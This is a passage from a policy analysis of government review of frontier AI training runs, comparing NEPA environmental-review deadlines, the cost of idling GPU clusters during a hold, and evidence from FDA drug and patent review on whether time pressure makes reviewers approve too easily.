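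| Year of final EIS | Median time from notice of intent | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

The share of EISs that agencies finished within two years was the same in 2022, before the Act, as in 2024. The largest fall in the median came between 2019 and 2021. Hochman's *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) notes that the council's regulations set targets of two years for an EIS and one year for an EA in July 2020. Those targets might explain some of the fall, although the median was already falling by then and most of the EISs that agencies finished in 2021 must have begun earlier.

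These figures can't show whether the deadlines shortened reviews, because they group EISs by the year they ended. An EIS that began after the Act and ended by December 2024 took less than 19 months, so it necessarily met the deadline. Any slower EIS that began at the same time was still unfinished and doesn't appear in the table. The Council on Environmental Quality acknowledged this problem and suggested survival analysis, which would follow every EIS that began in a given period, including the unfinished ones, and estimate the chance that a review is still incomplete after one year, two years and so on.

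In June 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) gave Congress the first count of missed deadlines. It found 153 late EAs and two late EISs in the two years after the Act. Hardly any EIS could have been late yet, because one that began on the day the Act took effect was not due until June 3, 2025, the last day of the period. One of the two late EISs was a review of sunscreen ingredients whose listed deadline fell three weeks before the Act became law. The other concerned a power line in South Carolina and had been going on since 2005.

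The number of late EAs is more informative. If agencies prepare about 4,000 EAs a year (4 percent of 100,000 actions), then about 4 percent of those begun in the first year were late. The real share is probably higher, because the council relied on agencies to list their own missed deadlines and told them they didn't need to reply if they had missed none. The Department of the Interior, whose bureaus completed more than a quarter of all EISs in 2010–2018, isn't in the count, either because it met every deadline or because it didn't reply. The list also contains errors, including an EA with a start date two weeks after the council sent the report.

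The Army Corps of Engineers had 85 of the 153 late environmental assessments, many of them for docks, seawalls and dredging. The Corps often blamed the delays on the applicant or another agency, and in other cases on its own workload.

### What the 2025 and 2026 data add

The next annual count should have been the first real test of the EIS deadline, because EISs that began between June 2023 and June 2024 came due between June 2025 and June 2026. But as of August 2026, the newest reports on timing and deadlines in the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Publications and Reports* were from 2025. A bill that passed the House, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would require the council to publish separate figures for the periods before and after the 2023 Act.

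Other recent sources are narrower. Hochman, who works on energy policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists EISs completed or under way as of March 2026, but some of the newer records have no start date, so their durations can't be calculated. The Permitting Council's *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2026) counts 27 reviews and authorizations that agencies completed from January to March for projects the Council tracks. The report compares schedules with each project's original plan, which may not match the deadlines in the Act.

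Some reviews appear to have become very fast. According to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, an EIS usually takes about two years, but the Interior Department has announced a plan to complete them in no more than a month and has approved one EA after 14 days. These examples show what an agency can do when its leaders make speed a priority, but they don't show how often reviews are this fast or what the fast ones left out.

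The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) suggests that agencies could also save time by reusing earlier reviews. It examined 1,326 EAs and EISs for low-carbon energy and related technologies. In 161, agencies used or prepared a broad review covering many similar projects, or a "tiered" review that relied on an earlier broad one. Tiered EISs had a shorter median time than standard ones. Agencies may choose simpler projects for tiering, which would explain part of the difference. Still, the second review of a similar project should probably take less time than the first, and AI developers also repeat much of their work from one model to the next.

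### Changes since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to propose withdrawing its NEPA regulations, which had set common procedures for the whole government since 1978. The council removed them all in April and issued a final rule in January 2026, according to Pillsbury. Each agency now writes its own procedures, with guidance from the council. Interior published its final version in February 2026.

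In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed what NEPA reviews must cover. It ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the EIS for a railway that would carry crude oil did not have to consider the effects of drilling for that oil or refining it elsewhere. The court also told judges to give agencies substantial deference on what a review covers and how well it describes the effects. This decision might shorten reviews more than the page limits do, because agencies that worry less about losing in court have less reason to write long ones.

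In July 2025 Congress let applicants shorten the deadline for an EIS to one year, and for an EA to 180 days, by paying 125 percent of what the agency expects to spend on preparing or supervising the document. Under the proposal described in ENR's *Senate committee advances budget with fast tracked NEPA option*, an EA's 180 days would start when the applicant paid, and an EIS's year would start with the notice of intent. The fee applies at every agency, according to ICF's *What project sponsors need to know about NEPA implementation*. It pays for the review itself, so it could help an agency that is short of staff, but it can't speed up decisions by another agency or a state. There seems to be no public data on how many applicants have paid or whether their reviews finished on time.

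On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. Opponents now have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, instead of up to six years, and can sue only over issues they raised during the public comment period. A court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back to the agency for correction, and the project can go ahead in the meantime.

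The rule on remedies probably matters more than the 150-day filing period. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) strongly criticizes the bill but doubts that the shorter filing period is much of a problem, because opponents usually sue as quickly as they can. Under the new remedies rule, a NEPA lawsuit could last for years without stopping construction, so past figures on litigation delays will be a poor guide to future projects.

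As introduced in September, the bill also had unusual penalties for late agencies. Senior career officials responsible for an overdue review would have to spend at least half of each week resolving the delay. The head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency had issued the review and all remaining permits for the project. Bookbinder questions whether such penalties are constitutional. They address a weakness of the 2023 Act, under which an agency faces few consequences for missing a deadline and the applicant has to go to court to get a new deadline.

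These changes will make it harder to isolate the effect of the 2023 deadlines. An agency that began an EIS in July 2023 and finished it within two years had a deadline, but it also had a new administration, fewer regulations and, in the last weeks, a more lenient Supreme Court. Agencies now have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures again. An EIS that begins that day and takes the full two years will not appear in the data until mid-2029.

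## What would a review of 30 days, one year or several years cost?

A 30-day hold on 100,000 H100s would cost about $170 million in rent if the chips stood idle, or roughly $610 million including the profit lost because the model comes out late. Two years of idle rent would come to $4.1 billion, but that is a poor forecast because no developer would keep a cluster empty for that long.

### The combined estimate

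As before, the cost of a hold is

cost = K × T × (1 − r) + L(T)

The table varies the length of the hold, T, and the recovery share, r. It sets the daily carrying cost, K, at $5.64 million, which is the rent on 100,000 H100s at $2.35 per GPU-hour. The loss from being late, L, comes from the earlier example of a company of Anthropic's size. That example assumes that 20 percent of revenue depends on the new model and that rivals, who don't wait, catch up after 120 days.

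| Length of hold | Chip cost, r = 0 | Chip cost, r = 0.9 | Loss from being late | Total, r = 0 | Total, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $170 million | $17 million | $440 million | $610 million | $460 million |
| 90 days | $510 million | $51 million | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| One year | $2.1 billion | $210 million | $1.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
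| Two years | $4.1 billion | $410 million | $1.8 billion | $5.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 4.5 years | $9.3 billion | $930 million | $1.8 billion | $11.0 billion | $2.7 billion |

Most of the cost of a short hold comes from being late. That loss stops growing after 120 days, when the earning window ends, so a developer that reuses its chips well incurs most of its losses in the first four months.

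By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay would cost it about $620 million in lost profit. Its current models stay on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise is only weak evidence that the delay was cheap, because $620 million is around a tenth of a percent of the value of a company worth several hundred billion dollars, too little to detect in an 8 percent movement.

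Newer prices would raise the chip costs. A 30-day hold on 100,000 chips uses 72 million GPU-hours, so each extra dollar in the hourly price adds $72 million. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those prices, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for 30 days would cost $197 million to $254 million.

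Estimates for the B200 differ much more. The SemiAnalysis composite was $3.68 in November. The trading platform Ornn listed $6.75 on September 7, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The highest figure, an implied price of $9.52 in late November, comes from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Thirty idle days would cost $265 million at the lowest of these prices and $685 million at the highest. Part of the gap may be the difference between long contracts and short rentals. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, which sells spare capacity at short notice. But a developer that is free to redirect its chips should also recover more when prices are this high, because demand is strong.

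### Why the long rows are not forecasts

Two years of rent on an idle cluster comes to slightly more than the $4 billion it cost to install. An owner would put the chips to other work or sell them long before then. A developer renting on 90 days' notice could leave and pay at most about $510 million, however long the review lasted. Subletting is harder, but SemiAnalysis has heard of renters who divide up their clusters and do it.

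Under some contracts, a developer would have to find other work for its chips during a review. According to Forlini, Anthropic's computing deals last from one to 20 years, and it owes $125.2 billion in rent on five-year leases for dedicated data centers. A developer that expected a long review might not order the chips at all.

The rent in the table also stays at $2.35 for all 4.5 years. If rents fell by 21 percent a year, as they did between 2023 and 2025, the bill for 4.5 idle years would be about $5.7 billion instead of $9.3 billion.

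Meanwhile, the proposed model would become obsolete. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, rivals' runs would be about 25 times larger in two years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only a twelfth as much computation after two years, and the cluster could finish it in a little over two days instead of 29. After 4.5 years it would take about two and a half hours. Neither trend is certain to last that long, but even half the progress would leave little reason to train the model as planned.

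A multi-year review therefore acts as a ban on that run. Some runs may deserve a ban, but an agency that intends to refuse a run protects the public just as well by refusing it after 30 days. The developer could then commit its chips to other work instead of holding them for an approval that might still come.

### Why NEPA's review times don't transfer directly

An environmental review usually comes before construction. A company waiting for permission to build a wind farm may be paying for land, engineers and lawyers, but it has probably not installed any turbines. A two-year review therefore costs less than leaving finished turbines idle for two years.

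AI chips also have shorter working lives than most of what NEPA covers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that AI hardware lasts around four years, with better chips arriving every year, while a gas turbine takes closer to 20 years to pay off. The median environmental impact statement (EIS) in 2024 took 2.2 years, which is 55 percent of the chip's life but 11 percent of the turbine's payoff period.

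Even the minor steps of a NEPA review would be expensive while a cluster sat idle. The rules that applied until 2025 generally required agencies to wait at least 30 days between publishing a final EIS and making a decision. The median gap was 2.8 months, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. A gap of that length would add about $480 million in idle rent for the example cluster after the analysis was complete.

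If a pre-training review took as long as an EIS and started when the chips were ready, a hold of less than a year would be unusual. Agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 EISs in the council's data, about 6 percent, within a year. But a government need not copy that schedule or wait until the chips are ready to start the review.

### Applying before the chips are ready

A developer can shorten or avoid a hold by applying for review while its data center is under construction, which often gives it several months. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that new Blackwell systems would not arrive until June or July, and that customers had already booked all the capacity coming online until August or September. A developer that applied six months before its chips arrived would avoid any hold under a 30-day or 90-day review. Under a one-year review, it would still wait six months, which would cost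 about $1.0 billion if the chips stood idle. A developer with an existing cluster could apply while its previous training run was still using the cluster.

To apply early, a developer would have to settle its plan months ahead, because officials would need to know the size of the run, the data, the security arrangements and the capabilities the developer expects. Companies do plan their computing far in advance. Forlini reports that Anthropic has signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Describing a model that far ahead is much harder, because its design depends on experiments that nobody has run yet.

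An agency could insist that the developer train exactly the model it described, using the methods available before the review. Over six months, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.9 at Whitfill and colleagues' rate, so the developer would need 1.9 times the computation to match a model trained with the new methods. On the example cluster, that adds about 25 days and $140 million to a 29-day run, which is still far less than the cost of leaving the chips idle for six months.

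If the agency allows changes, the developer could train with the approved amount of computation and the newest methods, and produce a more capable model than the one officials assessed.

### Staged approval

Staged approval could deal with many of these changes. IFP says Exxon uses "stage-gating" to develop energy technology. The company divides a project into steps with milestones and commits more money only as uncertainty shrinks, which limits how much it can lose at each step.

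A regulator could adapt this to training runs. While the data center was under construction, the regulator would approve limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP and a security standard for the model's weights. Just before the run, the developer would submit its final plan, and the regulator would check only whether the plan stayed within those limits. During the run, the developer would test partly trained versions of the model and would have to stop if one showed a capability the approval didn't cover.

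Suppose the agency approved up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens, a run that needs 1.2 × 10^26. The developer could later increase the data to 24 trillion tokens without asking again, because the run would need 1.44 × 10^26, which is still under the limit. If it doubled the number of weights, the run would exceed the limit and the developer would have to apply for an amendment. Officials could review the amendment without repeating the rest of the assessment, much as a tiered NEPA review relies on an earlier, broader one.

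A 180-day review that began when the chips were ready would cost $1.0 billion in idle chips. If a 180-day main review ended before the chips were ready, leaving only a ten-day final check, the idle chips would cost $56 million.

The drawback is that each stage can add another delay. IFP concedes that stage-gating takes a lot of work and time. Stopping in the middle of a run would be especially wasteful because the developer would have no other work lined up. A FLOP limit also doesn't account for better algorithms, so the tests during training would have to catch what the earlier approval missed.

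### When is a hold worth its cost?

A simple break-even test compares the cost of a hold with the harm it prevents. The hold is worth its cost if

Δp × H > C

Δp is the amount by which the review lowers the probability of the harm, H is the size of the harm in dollars, and C is the cost of the hold. For a $100 billion loss and a hold that costs $170 million,

$170 million / $100 billion = 0.0017, or 0.17 percentage points

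A review would be worth its cost if it cut the probability from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, but not if it cut it only to 0.9 percent. Because the result depends on how much the review lowers the risk, reviewing a very dangerous run might still not be worth the cost if officials had no way to detect the danger or the developer had no way to reduce it.

The test should cover all the runs the agency holds, including the harmless ones. Suppose one frontier run in 100 would cause a $100 billion loss, and the review catches 30 percent of those. The review then lowers the probability of such a loss by an average of 0.3 percentage points per run, which is worth $300 million. That justifies the $170 million cost of idle chips, but not the $610 million total that includes the developer's lost profit.

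Which of those costs to use depends on whose losses count. If a customer buys a rival's model because the developer's is late, the rival gains some of what the developer loses. An estimate of the hold's cost to the public should therefore leave out most of that lost profit, but include the cost of delaying the benefits people would get from the model.

### What the public loses by waiting

Amodei expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and a review that delayed them would do real harm. If benefits worth V dollars a day arrive d days later, the public loses d × V dollars.

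Suppose, for illustration, that the next generation of AI would benefit the public by $1 trillion a year, or $2.7 billion a day. A 30-day hold that delayed all of those benefits equally would cost $82 billion. But one late run may delay overall progress much less. If a hold delays useful capabilities by only about 6 percent of its length, as it does dangerous ones in the AI Futures Project's model, a 30-day hold would delay them by about two days and cost $5.5 billion. People who cite this result to argue that a hold does little to slow dangerous AI should also accept that it does little to slow new medicines.

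The table gives the fall in probability, in percentage points, that would justify a 30-day hold.

| Costs included | Harm of $100 billion | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips only ($170 million) | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| Idle chips and the developer's lost profit ($610 million) | 0.61 | 0.061 | 0.0061 |
| Idle chips and public benefits two days later ($5.6 billion) | 5.6 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
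| Idle chips and public benefits 30 days later ($82 billion) | 82 | 8.2 | 0.82 |

The rent on the chips is small compared with the public's losses from delayed progress. Even if a government put every chip to use during the hold, a month-long review would do more harm than good if it delayed valuable progress without making anyone safer.

### Why people dispute the probabilities

No frontier training run has caused a $100 billion loss, so nobody can estimate p by counting past cases, the way insurers estimate the risk of a house fire. The effect of a review is even harder to estimate, because no such review exists yet.

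Experts also disagree about how much a short delay can achieve. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Larsen and Dean think that even a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on more durable rules. If they are right, delaying a run by 30 days and then approving it would hardly change the risk, and a review would be useful mainly when the government refused the run.

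How much a delay reduces risk depends largely on what people do with the time. When Anthropic delayed its run, it moved more than 100 technical employees to projects including alignment research, according to Rojas. Altman has also suggested slowing AI development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A 30-day wait while an application sits unread costs the developer just as much as one used in these ways, but does far less to reduce the risk.

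A hold could increase the risk if a less careful developer moved ahead. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley writes that Amodei has repeatedly put the probability of doom at around 15 to 25 percent, then imagines a careful developer with about an 80 percent chance of things going well, against 60 percent for anyone else. On those numbers, if a hold raised the chance of someone else getting there first by one percentage point, it would add 0.2 points to the probability of disaster, more than cancelling a reduction of 0.17 points.

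This danger is smaller if the developer waiting for approval has a large lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, that computing power increasingly runs the AI researchers as well as their experiments. Parrack considers several ways this argument could fail, including China pooling its computing power when American companies can't, and export controls on chips breaking down. A national lead over China also does little to protect a developer from an American rival that the review doesn't cover.

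The size of the harm, H, is just as hard to agree on. The test works reasonably well for a harm such as a large cyberattack, whose cost people can estimate. If the harm is human extinction, almost any value for H is so large that even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction would justify years of delay. The result then depends on whether the review lowers the risk at all, which has to be established separately from H.

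## Does the cost of delay make reviewers approve too easily?

Time pressure probably leads some reviewers to approve things they would otherwise have questioned. The best evidence comes from US patent examiners, who grant more applications when they have fewer hours for each one. Better-known studies, on drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved just before its deadlines, are more disputed. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether officials approve more readily when waiting costs the applicant more, though a developer with an idle cluster would put that kind of pressure on them.

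### Why a reviewer might give in

A developer can use invoices to show officials what each day of waiting costs, which is $5.6 million for the example cluster of 100,000 H100s. Officials can't describe the harm they might prevent nearly as precisely, because it is uncertain, could be years away, and would fall on people nobody can identify yet.

A deadline forces reviewers to decide on whatever evidence they have. Legislatures will probably want one, because they can set a limit of, say, 90 days even if they can't define an unacceptable training run. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* explains that Congress often can't specify in advance what an agency should decide, so it controls how or when the agency decides instead.

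Suppose an official weighs only the blame that might follow. Let p be the chance that a run is harmful, a the blame for approving a harmful run, and b the blame for holding up a safe one. The official approves when

p × a < (1 − p) × b, or p < b / (a + b)

If a bad approval brings nine times as much blame as a needless delay, the official approves any run with less than a 10 percent chance of harm. If missing a deadline triples the blame for delay, the cutoff rises to 25 percent, even though the run is no safer.

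Blame for delay can easily influence reviewers more than blame for a poor decision. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline. The damage to its reputation from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to arrive.

### Why an official might prefer to wait

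For decades, the main complaint about the FDA was that it was too slow. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain the decision to Congress, but patients who die waiting for a good drug often never learn that it existed. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an award from President Kennedy for keeping thalidomide off the US market in the early 1960s, but reviewers don't get awards like that for approving a useful drug six months early.

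The Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets, says strict standards deprive patients of helpful drugs and discourage companies from developing new ones, while lax standards let unsafe drugs onto the market. Deadlines partly correct a bias toward delay by making delay visible. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explains in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in when a drug's deadline comes up.

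Officials can fear a bad approval much more than a delay and still approve too easily. On the earlier figures, a 30-day review costs $170 million in idle chips. If the review were certain to catch a run that would cause $100 billion of damage, it would be worth that cost whenever the chance of harm was above 0.17 percent. By that test, the official with the 10 percent cutoff would be far too lax. The same official would be too strict with a run whose worst plausible result was a $100 million loss.

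### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the FDA promises to decide 90 percent of applications on time. The deadline for ordinary new drugs was first 12 months and later 10. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which treat conditions that have no other satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing drugs.

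Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, which for rare events is close to being 5.5 times as likely. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were consistent with either a slight increase or a very large one.

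The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but replied that the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in the original results, 14 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the others. After the correction, the figures were 15 percent and 5 percent, so the risk for near-deadline drugs was three times that of the others, rather than nearly five times.

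Those percentages come to about 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 11 of the 226 others. With so few cases, small changes to the data can change the rates a lot. If four of the 13 turned out not to have real safety problems, the near-deadline rate would fall to about 10 percent.

The 2012 study used longer records. The table compares its odds ratios with the original ones from 2008.

| Later problem | Odds ratio in 2008 | Odds ratio in 2012 |
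|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| At least one dosage form discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Carpenter and colleagues also show convincingly that deadlines affect the timing of FDA decisions. Under the 12-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the twelfth month as in the fourteenth. When the deadline moved to 10 months, the surge in approvals moved to the tenth month, and in their sample the FDA approved no ordinary drugs in the eighth or ninth month.

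The link to safety is harder to establish. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also cause more problems later, so drugs approved near the deadline could have more problems even if nobody rushed. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues compared near-deadline drugs with drugs the FDA had approved at a similar point in the review before it had deadlines. The near-deadline drugs still had more problems. This comparison is the best answer to the objection, though drugs from different decades may differ in other ways.

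Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, economists at the FDA, report in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant once they correct errors in the 2012 data and account for other differences between drugs. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a later study by FDA staff of more than 200 drugs, 11 of which were eventually withdrawn. The study found that how close a drug's approval came to the deadline did not help predict withdrawals or black-box warnings. The FDA has a stake in these results, but it was right about some of the errors in 2008.

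A study in the medical journal JAMA, whose abstract appears in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, covered every new drug the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. A quick review may mean that the drug was easy to assess, so hurrying a hard case is more likely to cause safety problems than speed in general.

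None of this proves that deadlines make the FDA approve drugs it would otherwise refuse. Carpenter and colleagues looked only at drugs that won approval, and the FDA can also meet a deadline by turning an application down, which sends the work back to the company. Their data on advisory committees suggest that reviewers may instead run short of time to settle the warnings and other safety measures that go with an approval. Similarly, an AI agency could be right to allow a run but have no time to work out which security conditions the run needed.

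### Rushing without a deadline

Abolishing formal deadlines might not stop officials from rushing. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.6 percent of them in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. No country seems to have set its regulators a quota for these dates, so officials were probably trying to finish pending work before the holidays or the end of the year.

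The drugs from these surges had more reported side effects, including more hospitalizations and deaths. Cohen and colleagues checked whether December's drugs were more novel or treated different diseases, and whether companies had timed their applications to get a hurried review. None of these explained the pattern. The December surge was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs in the months before.

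A rushed official could clear a backlog just as easily by refusing every application, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials lean toward approval because outsiders judge them by the number of drugs they approve, while side effects can take years to appear. Companies and patient groups also push for approval.

They roughly estimate that rushed drug reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They don't conclude that the public is worse off overall, because they can't measure how much patients gained from getting the drugs sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, even a hurried approval might do more good than harm.

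### Were the faster reviews worth it?

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee program was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also counted the harm from every drug that companies submitted under the program and later withdrew for safety reasons, and estimated a loss of at most about 56,000 years. The journal version, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, put the net gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion.

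A higher estimate of the harm from one drug could reverse that result. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted about 1,350 deaths from Vioxx, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. Most side effects are never reported to the FDA. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues used medical records instead, and estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44 percent of those cases were fatal and each death took 16.2 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, the lower figure comes to about 630,000 lost years, or twice the largest estimate of the program's benefit.

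Another FDA official objected that Graham's estimate of the deaths came from a model that relied on many assumptions. The FDA might also have approved Vioxx without a deadline, so it would be unfair to blame all those deaths on faster review. Still, one mistake can cancel the whole benefit of an agency's years of good decisions. A review of frontier training runs would have the same problem if most runs were harmless and a few could do enormous damage.

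### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The patent evidence is more convincing because it follows the same examiners as their time per application shrinks. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the Patent Office's rule that examiners get less time for each application after every promotion. A senior examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as long as a junior one at GS-7 for the same kind of application. The average allotment is only around 19 hours.

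Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotions, adjusting for experience. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions that might rule out a patent and granted more applications. They estimated that giving everyone as much time as a GS-7 examiner would cut the overall grant rate by roughly 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth. They also found that the additional patents were of below-average quality, so the busier examiners were not just correcting excessive caution.

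A promotion changes an examiner's hours and also gives them more authority to decide without a supervisor. But this design avoids the main weakness of the drug studies, because harder applications don't explain why the same examiner becomes more generous after a promotion.

Time pressure favors approval in patent review partly because an applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it, and finding one takes time. Under Amodei's proposed power to block runs, the reviewer would also have to find a reason to refuse. Under Belfield's proposal, the developer would have to make the case for safety, so an overworked reviewer could refuse simply because the argument was incomplete.

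### Promises that replace an environmental review

Under NEPA, an agency can sometimes avoid a full environmental impact statement (EIS) by getting the applicant to promise measures that reduce the damage (mitigation). Suppose a mine would pollute a stream, and the company agrees to build a treatment plant. The agency can then conclude in a shorter environmental assessment (EA) that the remaining effects won't be significant. Lawyers call this conclusion a mitigated finding of no significant impact. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld one for mineral drilling in Montana's Cabinet Mountains, where the Forest Service had required measures to protect grizzly bears.

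The applicant has a strong reason to make such promises, since an EA is usually much quicker than an EIS. The public may gain as well. NEPA doesn't require an agency to reduce the damage that an EIS describes, so a promise to build a treatment plant can protect a stream better than an EIS would.

The arrangement is weak if nobody checks that the company built the plant. In 2011 the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to rely only on mitigation they had the authority and money to carry out, and to monitor it. The government doesn't appear to publish how many findings depend on mitigation, or how often applicants keep their promises.

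The number of EISs has fallen. Agencies completed 1,776 in 1976, but from 2010 to 2018 they made an average of only 139 decisions a year based on one, according to Rossetti (2021), *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays*. Mitigated findings probably account for some of the fall. Categorical exclusions or a drop in the number of large federal projects might also have contributed, and the totals don't show how much each did.

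An AI regulator would face the same temptation. If a developer with an idle cluster offered to improve its security during the run, approving on that condition could be quicker than deciding whether its current security was good enough. This might be sensible if inspectors visited the data center a week later and could stop the run.

### Are quick environmental reviews worse?

Rossetti, writing for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, uses lawsuits as a rough measure of review quality. The Forest Service's median review took 2.9 years, and the agency faced 1.4 times the expected number of NEPA lawsuits. The Federal Highway Administration's median review took 6.9 years, and it faced 0.3 times the expected number. Rossetti concludes that forcing agencies to write shorter or faster reviews could backfire if courts then sent the reviews back for more work.

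This is weak evidence that haste causes lawsuits. The Forest Service plans logging on public land that national environmental groups watch closely, whereas a highway may have more local supporters, so the Forest Service might attract more lawsuits even if it took seven years over every review. To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare similar projects within one agency, some of which had tighter deadlines for reasons unrelated to how controversial they were.

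Court results provide a little more support. The government won about 70 percent of all NEPA cases from 2001 to 2013, but only 58 percent of those about whether an EIS was adequate, so some of the documents evidently were inadequate. But the courts were judging whether the agency had studied the effects properly, not whether it should have approved the project.

Rossetti also warns that agencies might respond to a deadline by rejecting projects they would otherwise have approved, or by not reviewing them at all. So a tight deadline could make an AI regulator too strict, particularly if it can refuse a run without giving detailed reasons.

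### What happens when time runs out

A deadline's effect depends on what happens if the agency misses it. A statute could make approval automatic, make refusal automatic, or let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

Automatic approval puts all the pressure on the agency. From 1938 to 1962, a US company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. That protection depended on one stubborn reviewer. The reviews still unfinished at a deadline are also likely to be the difficult ones, so automatic approval would let through some of the runs that most needed a closer look.

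Agencies and applicants can also agree to get around such a rule. States have at most a year to decide whether a federally licensed dam meets their water-quality standards, and a state that takes longer loses the right to decide. For more than a decade, the owner of several dams on the Klamath River withdrew and resubmitted the same request every year so that California and Oregon would not run out of time. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the states had lost that right anyway.

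Automatic approval is easier to defend when officials can still step in later. A company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after it applies to the FDA unless the agency puts the trial on hold, and the FDA can also stop a trial that is under way. A similar rule could apply to training runs. Stopping a run would waste some compute, but a half-trained model on a secure cluster is much easier to contain than a drug that millions of people already take.

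Automatic refusal protects the public when a review is unfinished, but it also lets officials block a run by doing nothing, so the developer would need a quick appeal. Similarly, under English planning law, if a local authority doesn't decide an application in time, the applicant can appeal as though the authority had refused it.

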